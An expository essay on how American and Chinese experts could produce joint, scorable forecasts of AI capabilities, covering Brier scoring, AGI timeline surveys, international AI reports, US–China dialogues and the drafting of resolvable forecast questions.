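# Joint Forecasts of AI Capabilities by Experts from Rival States

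## AI forecasts and why rival states might want a shared one

A joint forecast of AI capabilities is a set of probabilities that experts from two or more sides publish together, on questions stated in advance, with any remaining disagreement shown. The sides that matter most are the United States and China, which lead AI development and compete over it. Each government has to guess when AI systems will reach capabilities that would change its security. Each also has to guess what the other expects, which is often harder.

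### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that an event will happen. Unless that chance is 0 or 100 percent, a single outcome cannot prove the forecast wrong, so forecasters have to be judged on many forecasts. The usual first test is calibration, which means that of all the events a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent should have happened. A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

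The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects this. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave 70 percent to all ten is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21. One who gave 90 percent to the seven and 10 percent to the other three averages 0.01, because she could tell the events apart.

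Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most are generalists, but their pooled forecasts have often matched or beaten those of specialists on well-specified questions whose answers are known within a year or two.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined capability. In practice, a forecaster gives a few points on it, such as 10 percent by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2034 and 90 percent by 2060. Headlines usually quote only the median, which here is the end of 2034. But another forecaster with the same median might give only a 2 percent chance by the end of 2028, and that difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to hurry.

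### Who forecasts AI, and how far apart they are

RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the field in April 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which collects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the report, AGI mostly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They do not present it as a systematic review, but it is a useful overview.

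| Source of the forecast | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus community, early 2026 | AGI under the platform's own, lower bar | about 2033 |
| Cotra's computing-power model, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
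| Similar models with updated trends | Transformative AI | about 2030 |
| Some heads of leading AI labs, early 2026 | AGI | within one to four years |

The two answers from 2023 are 69 years apart, partly because automating all labour requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But Sarma and colleagues also treat the gap as evidence that survey answers depend on wording, and they report that different framings of the same definition shift answers by ten to fifteen years. They also mention an older finding, based on a small dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked.

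Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can post probabilities, which the site scores once the answer is known. Its users' median forecast for when AGI will arrive moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. On prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Both need a concrete rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, which tends to describe something narrower and easier to achieve than what most people mean by the word. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than the surveys'. Markets also have trouble forecasting distant dates such as 2050, because few people will lock up money for decades to bet on them.

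The computing-power models start from hardware. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers could afford a benchmark amount of computation, typically an estimate of what the human brain performs. Better algorithms and faster growth in computing than the model assumed then moved the date earlier. Simple extrapolation from measured performance is more direct. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system completes in half of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the result was nearly five hours. Going from five hours to eighty, or two working weeks, takes four doublings. AI systems would get there in the spring of 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in the summer of 2028 if each takes eight. Later models have already gone well past five hours.

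Experts can disagree widely about AI even on a fairly concrete question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came out of work with AI. If that counts under the panel's rules, the first group's forecast has a squared error of about 0.04 and the second group's 0.49. One question can't show who forecasts better, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has hardly any forecasts with known outcomes against which to check calibration. It isn't clear that superforecasters can fill this gap, since in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they and the subject experts still disagreed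 substantially after months of discussion.

These figures show how far apart AI forecasters are, but none comes from a panel divided by nationality, so they don't show how far apart American and Chinese forecasters are. Better exchange of information may not bring the two sides together. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. So some of the disagreement in a US–China panel would probably have nothing to do with nationality.

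### What two rivals could do with common numbers

The simplest use of a shared forecast is to decide when an agreement has to be ready. Suppose negotiators want rules on a dangerous capability in force before the capability exists, and both sides accept the example timeline above, which gives a 10 percent chance that it exists by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2034. If they will tolerate a one-in-ten chance of being late, the rules must be in force by the end of 2028. If bargaining and setting up inspections take two years, work must start by the end of 2026. If they planned around the median instead, they would start at the end of 2032 and have an even chance of being late. The hard part is getting both governments to believe the 10 percent estimate.

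A second use of a shared forecast is to correct what each government believes about the other's expectations. Washington might think AGI is fifteen years away but hurry anyway, because it suspects that Beijing expects it in five and is acting on that. Beijing might then see the hurry, infer that Washington knows something, and speed up as well. Both would be acting on the short timeline even if neither believed it. A published forecast in which Chinese and American experts both gave long timelines would give each government less reason to think the other expects AGI soon. But this would work only if each government thought that the other side's experts had stated their real views and that those views resembled their own government's, which are demanding conditions. A joint forecast could also alarm two governments that had been fairly relaxed, if the experts put a high probability on AGI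 in 2029.

Common dates would also help rival states draft an agreement. Sarma and colleagues advise American planners to set triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research. Two governments could write similar triggers into an agreement and use a joint forecast to estimate when each would be met. In crises that RAND simulated in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The review does not divide participants by nationality, but two delegations that assumed different lead times would presumably also make different recommendations.

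The main doubt about a shared forecast is that governments may prefer their own private estimates, and they have some good reasons to. A government can draw on secret intelligence and, if its companies cooperate, on what happens inside their laboratories. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI already speeds up AI research as the most telling sign of rapid gains to come. The laboratories can best observe this but may not want to share what they see, so a public panel would lack some of the best evidence. A private estimate also doesn't commit anyone to it, so an official can revise it quickly without explaining the change to a rival or revealing what prompted it.

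A more basic objection is that the numbers may not matter much, because two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can still choose differently if they weigh the risks differently. Sarma and colleagues would rather have planners prepare for a range of plausible and serious scenarios than argue over exact probabilities, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This seems right for one state planning alone, but it is less convincing for two states making an agreement, which has to take effect on a date and at a threshold that both accept. A government could keep a private estimate and use a joint one for bargaining, but it would then go along with the joint one only while the two did not differ too much.

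### Contact between the two governments, and between scholars

China and the United States now hold official talks on AI, though the announced terms do not mention forecasting. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and the governments agreed to establish a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round was planned for November. In announcing the same agreement, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI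 tensions* (2026), but Xinhua's report calls it AI throughout. This difference suggests that agreeing on a shared definition of AGI will take some work.

The channel has a similar gap because the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A joint forecast binds nobody, so it need not conflict with this view, but an official who holds the view will probably scrutinize any shared document that seems to call for joint rules.

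Chinese commentary in October was more hopeful. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), which drew on conversations with people involved in the official and unofficial talks. It listed three matters on which the November round might make progress: common categories and grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework with room for more countries. A joint forecast would need something close to the first. The commentary argued that the two sides cannot coordinate later unless they agree on what counts as a major risk. They would also need that agreement before anyone could ask them both how probable a major risk is.

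It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent looked ahead to a dialogue in Shenzhen for sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the exchange. Five days after the summit the law scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*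 (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), still described the next round as planned for November. News coverage up to that day appears not to report that the exchange had happened. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Scholars and former officials have been talking for longer. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "track II". The participants cannot commit their governments, which leaves them freer to speak. R. David Edelman had spent seven years in one such dialogue, on AI and national security, when he spoke to Ryan Hass in Geneva for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank. They discussed shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for renewed talks between the governments. Members of a group like that have known each other for years and have no instructions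 on what to conclude. A joint forecast would need both conditions, which official delegations mostly lack. It is much less certain how independent the members are, especially those whose employers or funders have an interest in the answer.

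## Joint forecasts, consensus reports and averages

Three other products look like joint forecasts but don't show the odds that each side gives. A consensus report is a text whose wording all or most of its authors accept, and it usually contains no probabilities. An average of separate opinions is a figure calculated from people's answers, and those people need never have met or agreed on anything. A negotiated number is one that the two sides reach by bargaining, as they might over a tariff, and possibly nobody on either side believes it.

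A negotiated number can look the same as real agreement. Suppose American experts start at 60 percent, Chinese experts start at 10, and both end at 30. They may have persuaded each other, in which case they now agree, or 30 may just be the lowest number the Americans would sign and the highest the Chinese would. To find out, someone would have to ask each expert privately afterwards what odds they would give.

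### One event, 10 percent and 60 percent

Now suppose the two groups still disagree about whether a laboratory in either country will, by the end of 2030, run its AI research for three months with no human researchers. The Americans put the probability at 60 percent and the Chinese put it at 10, though this example is invented and would work as well with the numbers swapped. The organisers have to decide what to publish.

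American and Chinese experts could settle on a sentence such as "AI could plausibly take over AI research within several years". Everyone can sign it because "plausibly" can mean 10 percent or 60 percent. A reader learns little more than that neither group thinks the event impossible. Officials will then supply their own numbers. An official in Washington who has heard 60 percent from the American experts and one in Beijing who has heard 10 percent from the Chinese experts will both find that the sentence fits, and each may conclude that the other side agrees.

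If American experts put the chance at 60 percent and Chinese experts put it at 10, the simple average is 35 percent, though another pooling formula would give a different number. Neither group believes the chance is 35 percent, and the average would be the same if every expert had said 35. Suppose each government will open negotiations only if its own experts put the chance at 25 percent or more. A reader who sees only the average will expect both governments to negotiate, when Beijing would stay away. The governments would be harder to mislead, because an official who knows the Chinese answer, and that the two groups count equally, can work out the American one (2 × 35 − 10 = 60). So the average mostly hides the gap from the public. An average is still often a good best guess for a single decision-maker, who may not care who disagreed with whom.

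An agreed range of 10 to 60 percent keeps the low and high figures but doesn't show whether the experts are unsure or divided. Twenty experts who are all very unsure might publish that range, and so might two groups of ten who are each fairly confident but disagree. Shared uncertainty is a reason to gather more evidence, while a split between confident groups is a reason to find out why they differ. It is also hard to hold either group to a range, since both can say afterwards that it allowed for whatever happened.

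Publishing both groups' forecasts with their reasons tells the reader much more than a single joint figure. Suppose each group splits the question in two. Both put the chance that AI systems will be good enough to do the researchers' work in time at 75 percent. They then estimate the chance that, if the systems are good enough, some laboratory will let them run for three months without people. The Americans say 80 percent, because they expect competition to push firms into it. The Chinese say 13 percent, because they expect regulators to forbid it. Multiplying the parts gives 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 for the Americans and 0.75 × 0.13 ≈ 0.10 for the Chinese. The groups disagree about what companies and governments will allow, not about how fast AI is improving. Negotiators have some influence over what governments allow. In 2031 anyone can score the two forecasts. The Americans' squared error will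 be 0.16 if the event has happened and 0.36 if it hasn't, against 0.81 and 0.01 for the Chinese.

In one survey, economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters estimated how much AI would add to American productivity growth. According to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the great majority of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same pace of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb the technology. The panel gives no breakdown by nationality, so it isn't clear whether American and Chinese forecasters would disagree for the same reason.

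### Credible to whom

A forecast is credible to a reader who has good grounds to think that the experts gave their real views and that those views deserve weight. The same forecast can therefore be credible in one capital but not in the other. Governments, the other side's experts and outside readers would each check different things.

A government knows how it picked its own experts, but it will want to know who chose the other side's. An official in Beijing might ask whether the American experts own shares in AI companies, and one in Washington might ask whether the Chinese experts could safely give a number that their ministry disliked. A government tends to trust experts because it nominated them, and its rival tends to distrust them for the same reason. One way to ease this problem is to put the states and the scientists in separate bodies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's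 *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed this for the UN, with 40 member states on an advisory council and the experts on a separate committee.

The other side's experts can judge the technical argument, so they would look at the reasons and the dissents. If eleven Chinese experts all gave estimates between 9 and 11 percent and none dissented, their American colleagues would suspect an agreed line, and Chinese experts would be right to be just as suspicious if eleven Americans did the same. A published dissent is useful even to people who think it mistaken, because it is some evidence that members were free to disagree in public.

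Outside readers, such as other governments, journalists and researchers in other fields, mostly can't judge the technical reasons behind a joint forecast. They can check whether each question has resolution criteria, meaning a written rule and a data source for settling the answer, and whether the same forecasters were right before. The second check is barely possible yet for AI capabilities, because so few forecasts in the field have known outcomes. A new panel would probably have to build a track record on questions that resolve within a year or so.

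### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Two recent international reports, both with Chinese contributors, are close enough to joint forecasts to be worth testing against these definitions. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and also co-chairs the UN panel.

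Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 gives China's nominee as Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and many of the other nominees are government officials. Panel members gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content. The UK government's rules for the first edition also gave the chair the final decision. The procedures for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) ask the writers to work towards consensus and to explain where and why experts disagree, and they allow dissenting views in the text.

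Readers can infer from this that China's nominee had a chance to object to the draft, but not that he agrees with any sentence in it, because a disclaimer says the report need not represent the views of the chair, any adviser or any government. The report is closest to a consensus report, but the consensus is among its writers, who listened to the states' nominees.

The United States had a nominee in July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the finished report does not list it among the nominating countries. Bengio has said that the American government commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one, and it is unclear why. Even so, scholars at Stanford, Harvard and MIT are among the writers, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among the senior advisers.

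Bengio and colleagues used four scenarios for the years up to 2030. The OECD developed these from expert opinion and its own indicators of AI capability, as its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* explains.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
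| Progress slows | Useful assistants that manage longer tasks but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that take a person a month, under broad human direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise their own strategies | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

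Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities, and they say experts have little consensus on which is most likely. An official who expects a plateau and one who expects machines to outperform people by 2030 could both cite the same pages. They would learn that experts disagree, but not how much they disagree or whether Chinese and American experts tend to favour different scenarios.

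The same chapter does include some numbers from forecasting studies. In one, by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts saw an even chance that AI would solve 55 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a top score of 88 percent. If the two figures cover the same problems, AI passed the 2030 mark about four years early. This does not prove that the experts forecast badly, because a median forecast should be too late about half the time. But within five months of the chapter's publication, readers could see signs that AI was progressing faster than expected.

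Nobody can do the same with the four scenarios. The UN panel also wrote in July that improvement in AI "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", which ought to count against the scenario in which progress stalls. But the writers had not given that scenario a probability that they could lower in response.

Another pair of figures in the chapter is closer to a joint forecast, because two groups answered the same question. In a pilot study, participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as far in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters gave 8 percent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long projects. However, the groups differed by profession, and the study did not compare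 nationalities.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. The American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

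In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The debate, which the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises, is a good guide to what governments check. Ukraine's delegate objected to Russia's nominee, citing close links with Russian institutions. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat helping developing countries build their own capacity as a core issue. The American delegate called the panel and the UN's accompanying dialogue on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That seems to be an objection to the UN doing this work at all, so better rules for choosing experts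 would probably not have won American support.

The United States still sent officials to Geneva in July, when the panel presented its *Preliminary Report* to governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the American participation as working-level. The panel wrote the report in the three months after its first meeting. It is an ordinary consensus report, in which members affirm a "broad consensus" and the panel does not expect any of them to endorse every point. Readers can't tell who disagrees with which point, or whether the two American and two Chinese members agree on everything or differ sharply on the most important points.

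That page is probably the one on possible trajectories. The members sort future developments into three periods. In the short term they expect larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term they expect AI that can reason about cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents and the integration of AI with robots. In the long term they expect agents that improve themselves and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". They give no dates for the periods and no probabilities for the developments. In February, Bengio and colleagues had already described reasoning systems as mainstream, so part of the short-term forecast had arguably come true before the report came out. Because the long term could start in 2028 or in 2060, a government that expects self-improving AI in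 three years and one that expects it in forty can both accept the page, much as the two officials in the invented case could both accept "plausibly".

The panel's members do not seem to have had a rule against numbers. In the chapter on the economy, they quote other people's forecasts, which range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. They could have quoted forecasts of AI capabilities in the same way, though not for every capability that matters to rival states, because the Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military matters.

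Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the experts for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus in a very short time. It also named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation), which a sceptical reader might check. Its long list of subjects for future work does not include capability forecasts. A university centre doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but its response suggests that some readers value agreement across countries more than forecast dates.

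### Should such reports leave the numbers out?

There were reasons to leave new probabilities out of both reports. The UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and new probabilities would go beyond that. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have particular capabilities, and they recommend planning for several scenarios. On that view, four sketched scenarios are a more honest summary than a figure like 23 percent, which implies a precision that nobody has. If a UN body published a 60 percent chance of some dangerous capability by 2029, newspapers would also print the figure without the reasoning behind it, and many governments would read it as a call for regulation, which the panel has no mandate to make.

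Asking for probabilities can also make it harder to get experts to sign. Forty experts from around the world agreed on a text in three months, and they might not have done so if each had needed to defend a probability. A member who can sign "long-term" without trouble at home might hesitate over "40 percent by 2029", or might adjust the figure to suit an employer or a ministry, which would make it less valuable than a vague but honest statement.

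The worry that experts will deliberately skew their forecasts is serious. Resolving it depends on whether some procedure can get honest answers from people with something to lose, not on a better definition of a joint forecast.

The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because probabilities can express uncertainty. An expert who has very little idea can spread a timeline over most of a century, which shows how unsure they are. If a report leaves out probabilities, officials still have to assume them. An official setting a budget or the date of a treaty must act as though the chance is high or low, and a phrase like "medium-term" leaves them to guess with less knowledge than the experts have. The UN panel's page on trajectories gives treaty negotiators no date to work back from.

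Without numbers, the experts also can't build a track record. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. If that report has no dates either, outsiders in 2030 will have little way to tell whether the panel's members forecast well.

One document could include both consensus findings and forecasts. The main text could describe what AI systems can do now, where agreement is easier, and a short annex could give each side's probabilities on five or ten dated questions, with reasons, from members willing to provide them. The UN panel could try this on a small scale in a thematic brief, since it chooses the subjects of its briefs, but it would have to keep to non-military questions. The US government would probably discount anything the panel published. American and Chinese scholars who already meet unofficially would have less authority, but they would need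 far fewer people's consent to begin.

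## Questions that both sides can forecast and settle

Experts making a joint forecast would first have to agree on their questions, because two people can give very different dates for when AI will match humans and still expect the same things to happen. Suppose one expert says 2030 and another says 2050. The first may mean that an AI system will write software as well as a good engineer, and the second that machines will do every job, including plumbing. Each might accept the other's date under the other's definition. To find out whether they disagree, they need a question that both read the same way and a rule for deciding the outcome.

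### How far wording moves the dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should come close together, but the central forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, 69 years apart. Slow adoption by firms should not explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

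Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They note that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

The format of the answer matters too. Half the respondents gave the chance that machines would reach the milestone within a fixed number of years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance was at a fixed level, such as 50 percent. Both formats measure points on the same curve, but the answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same effect. The organisers do not seem to have published a round later than this one.

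Newer forecasts have not repeated that experiment, but they show how hard it is to compare dates across definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast when most of their panel would agree that such a system existed. A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher.

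The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. That is twenty years earlier than the date for 90 percent of tasks, even though the test is harder, aside from having no limit on cost. The difference is probably due to who answered. AI Digest ran the survey, but the AI Futures Project invited its blog readers to take part, so many respondents probably already follow AI forecasting closely.

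*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey about "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which machines reach when they beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. The 2016 and 2023 surveys use the same initials for a different event, so a chart that joins the HLMI dates from all three surveys with a line would mix two events.

### Where the respondents studied

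The most striking national difference comes from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Asian-educated researchers again gave earlier dates in 2022 and 2023.

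| Comparison | Survey | Gap in the date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation against every task | 2016 | 77 years |
| Degree in North America against degree in Asia | 2016 | 44 years |
| Every occupation against every task | 2023 | 69 years |
| Fixed years against fixed probabilities | 2023 | 17 years |
| Degree anywhere else against degree in Asia | 2023 | 11 years |

The 44-year regional gap and the 11-year gap from 2023 are not directly comparable, because the 2023 figure compares Asia with everyone else, including Europeans. In both years, though, whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations" affected the answer more than the respondent's region did.

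The 2016 answers about particular jobs are harder to interpret because the regional gaps vary in size and direction. For truck driving, Asian-educated respondents said 10.2 years and North Americans said 10.6. For shop assistants, the Asian-educated group said 10 years and North Americans said 20, so people don't simply agree more about jobs they can easily picture. Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers in 80 years, while the Asian-educated group expected it to take 109.

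Even if every respondent got the same questions, the gap between the groups could exist because they understood the wording differently, not because they hold different beliefs. That could happen if many of them were reading in a second language, and nobody seems to have tested it. Organisers could do so by randomly assigning bilingual researchers to an English or a Chinese version.

The sample is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues inferred respondents' country of origin from their undergraduate university, so a Tsinghua graduate at a laboratory in California counted as Asian. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia when surveyed. The surveys also reached only people who publish at the big international venues, which probably leaves out most of those who advise either government on security. The gap looks like a real difference between researchers who studied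 in different places, but it is weak evidence about what Chinese and American panels would say today.

There appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 of Chinese researchers' timelines, only second-hand evidence. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid acceleration once AI does the work of improving AI. One called Chinese companies "very application oriented" and interested in making money. This points in a different direction from the older surveys but doesn't contradict them, since someone can doubt an explosion and still expect capable machines soon. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from the China newsletter High Capacity, adds that Chinese researchers and technology executives talk openly about AGI, while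 policymakers seem less focused on a race to reach it.

### What Tsinghua and Brookings did about words

American and Chinese scholars have already worked on a common vocabulary. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American side, said participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they could understand each other. CISS fellow Dong Ting recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks, but the question of which risks they meant kept coming up.

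Each team wrote its own glossary instead of negotiating a single definition for each term, and they published the two side by side. Brookings (2024) released the American one in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026, the dialogue had gone through 14 rounds and each side had produced three reports on terminology.

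Parallel definitions suit a joint forecast better than a compromise definition would, because readers can see where the meanings differ. But a definition is usually not precise enough to serve as a forecast question. The American glossary defines loss of control as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, which leaves unclear whether a laboratory that loses track of one agent for an hour has lost control. Its entry for catastrophic risk is closer to a forecast question because it sets a threshold of permanent harm to at least 20 percent of a nation's population, though someone would still have to decide what counts as permanent harm.

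The American glossary has no entry for AGI, the term that matters most for timelines. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying describes the usual conception of AGI as a general-purpose system capable of "cross-domain learning, reasoning and adaptation". Some people would say that today's models already meet this definition, but nobody could say they meet one that requires beating a 90th-percentile professional at every desk job. A Chinese expert using the first definition and an American using the second could forecast dates twenty years apart even if they agreed about the technology.

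Organisers could find out whether the two groups disagree about timing or only about wording by having both forecast both definitions. If the Americans and the Chinese both say 2040 for the professional-level definition and 2029 for Lu's, their earlier dispute was about words. If they read the same definition, each in their first language, and the Americans say 2040 while the Chinese say 2055, they probably do disagree about timing. The organisers should also have a second translator turn the Chinese text back into English without seeing the original, so that they can catch any change in meaning before anyone forecasts.

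### From a definition to a question

Complete resolution criteria include a capability, a threshold, a date, a data source, a judge, and a rule for what happens if the source fails. Question writers tend to take the most care over the capability and the least over the source and its failure, which is where disputes arise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. But the test's problems change over time, and scores on a later set could be lower, so whether 33 percent has been reached depends on which set the question named.

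METR's time horizon is a good candidate for a US–China question, since forecasters already use it and the result is a number of hours. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, k sets how quickly success falls off with length, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is 50 percent. With k = 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against a common misreading. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for ten hours. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish them several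 times faster than people do.

A draft question could look like this.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Capability | Completing the kinds of software task that METR uses, measured by the 50 percent time horizon |
| Threshold | A central estimate of at least 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks |
| Date | For a model that the public could use by 31 December 2027 |
| Data source | METR's published estimates as they stand on 31 March 2028, including any corrections |
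| Judge | One person named by each side and a third whom both accept, who decide by majority and give written reasons |
| If the source fails | If METR has changed its tasks, the judges use the new ones, provided METR has scored at least five of the same models on both sets; otherwise the question is void |

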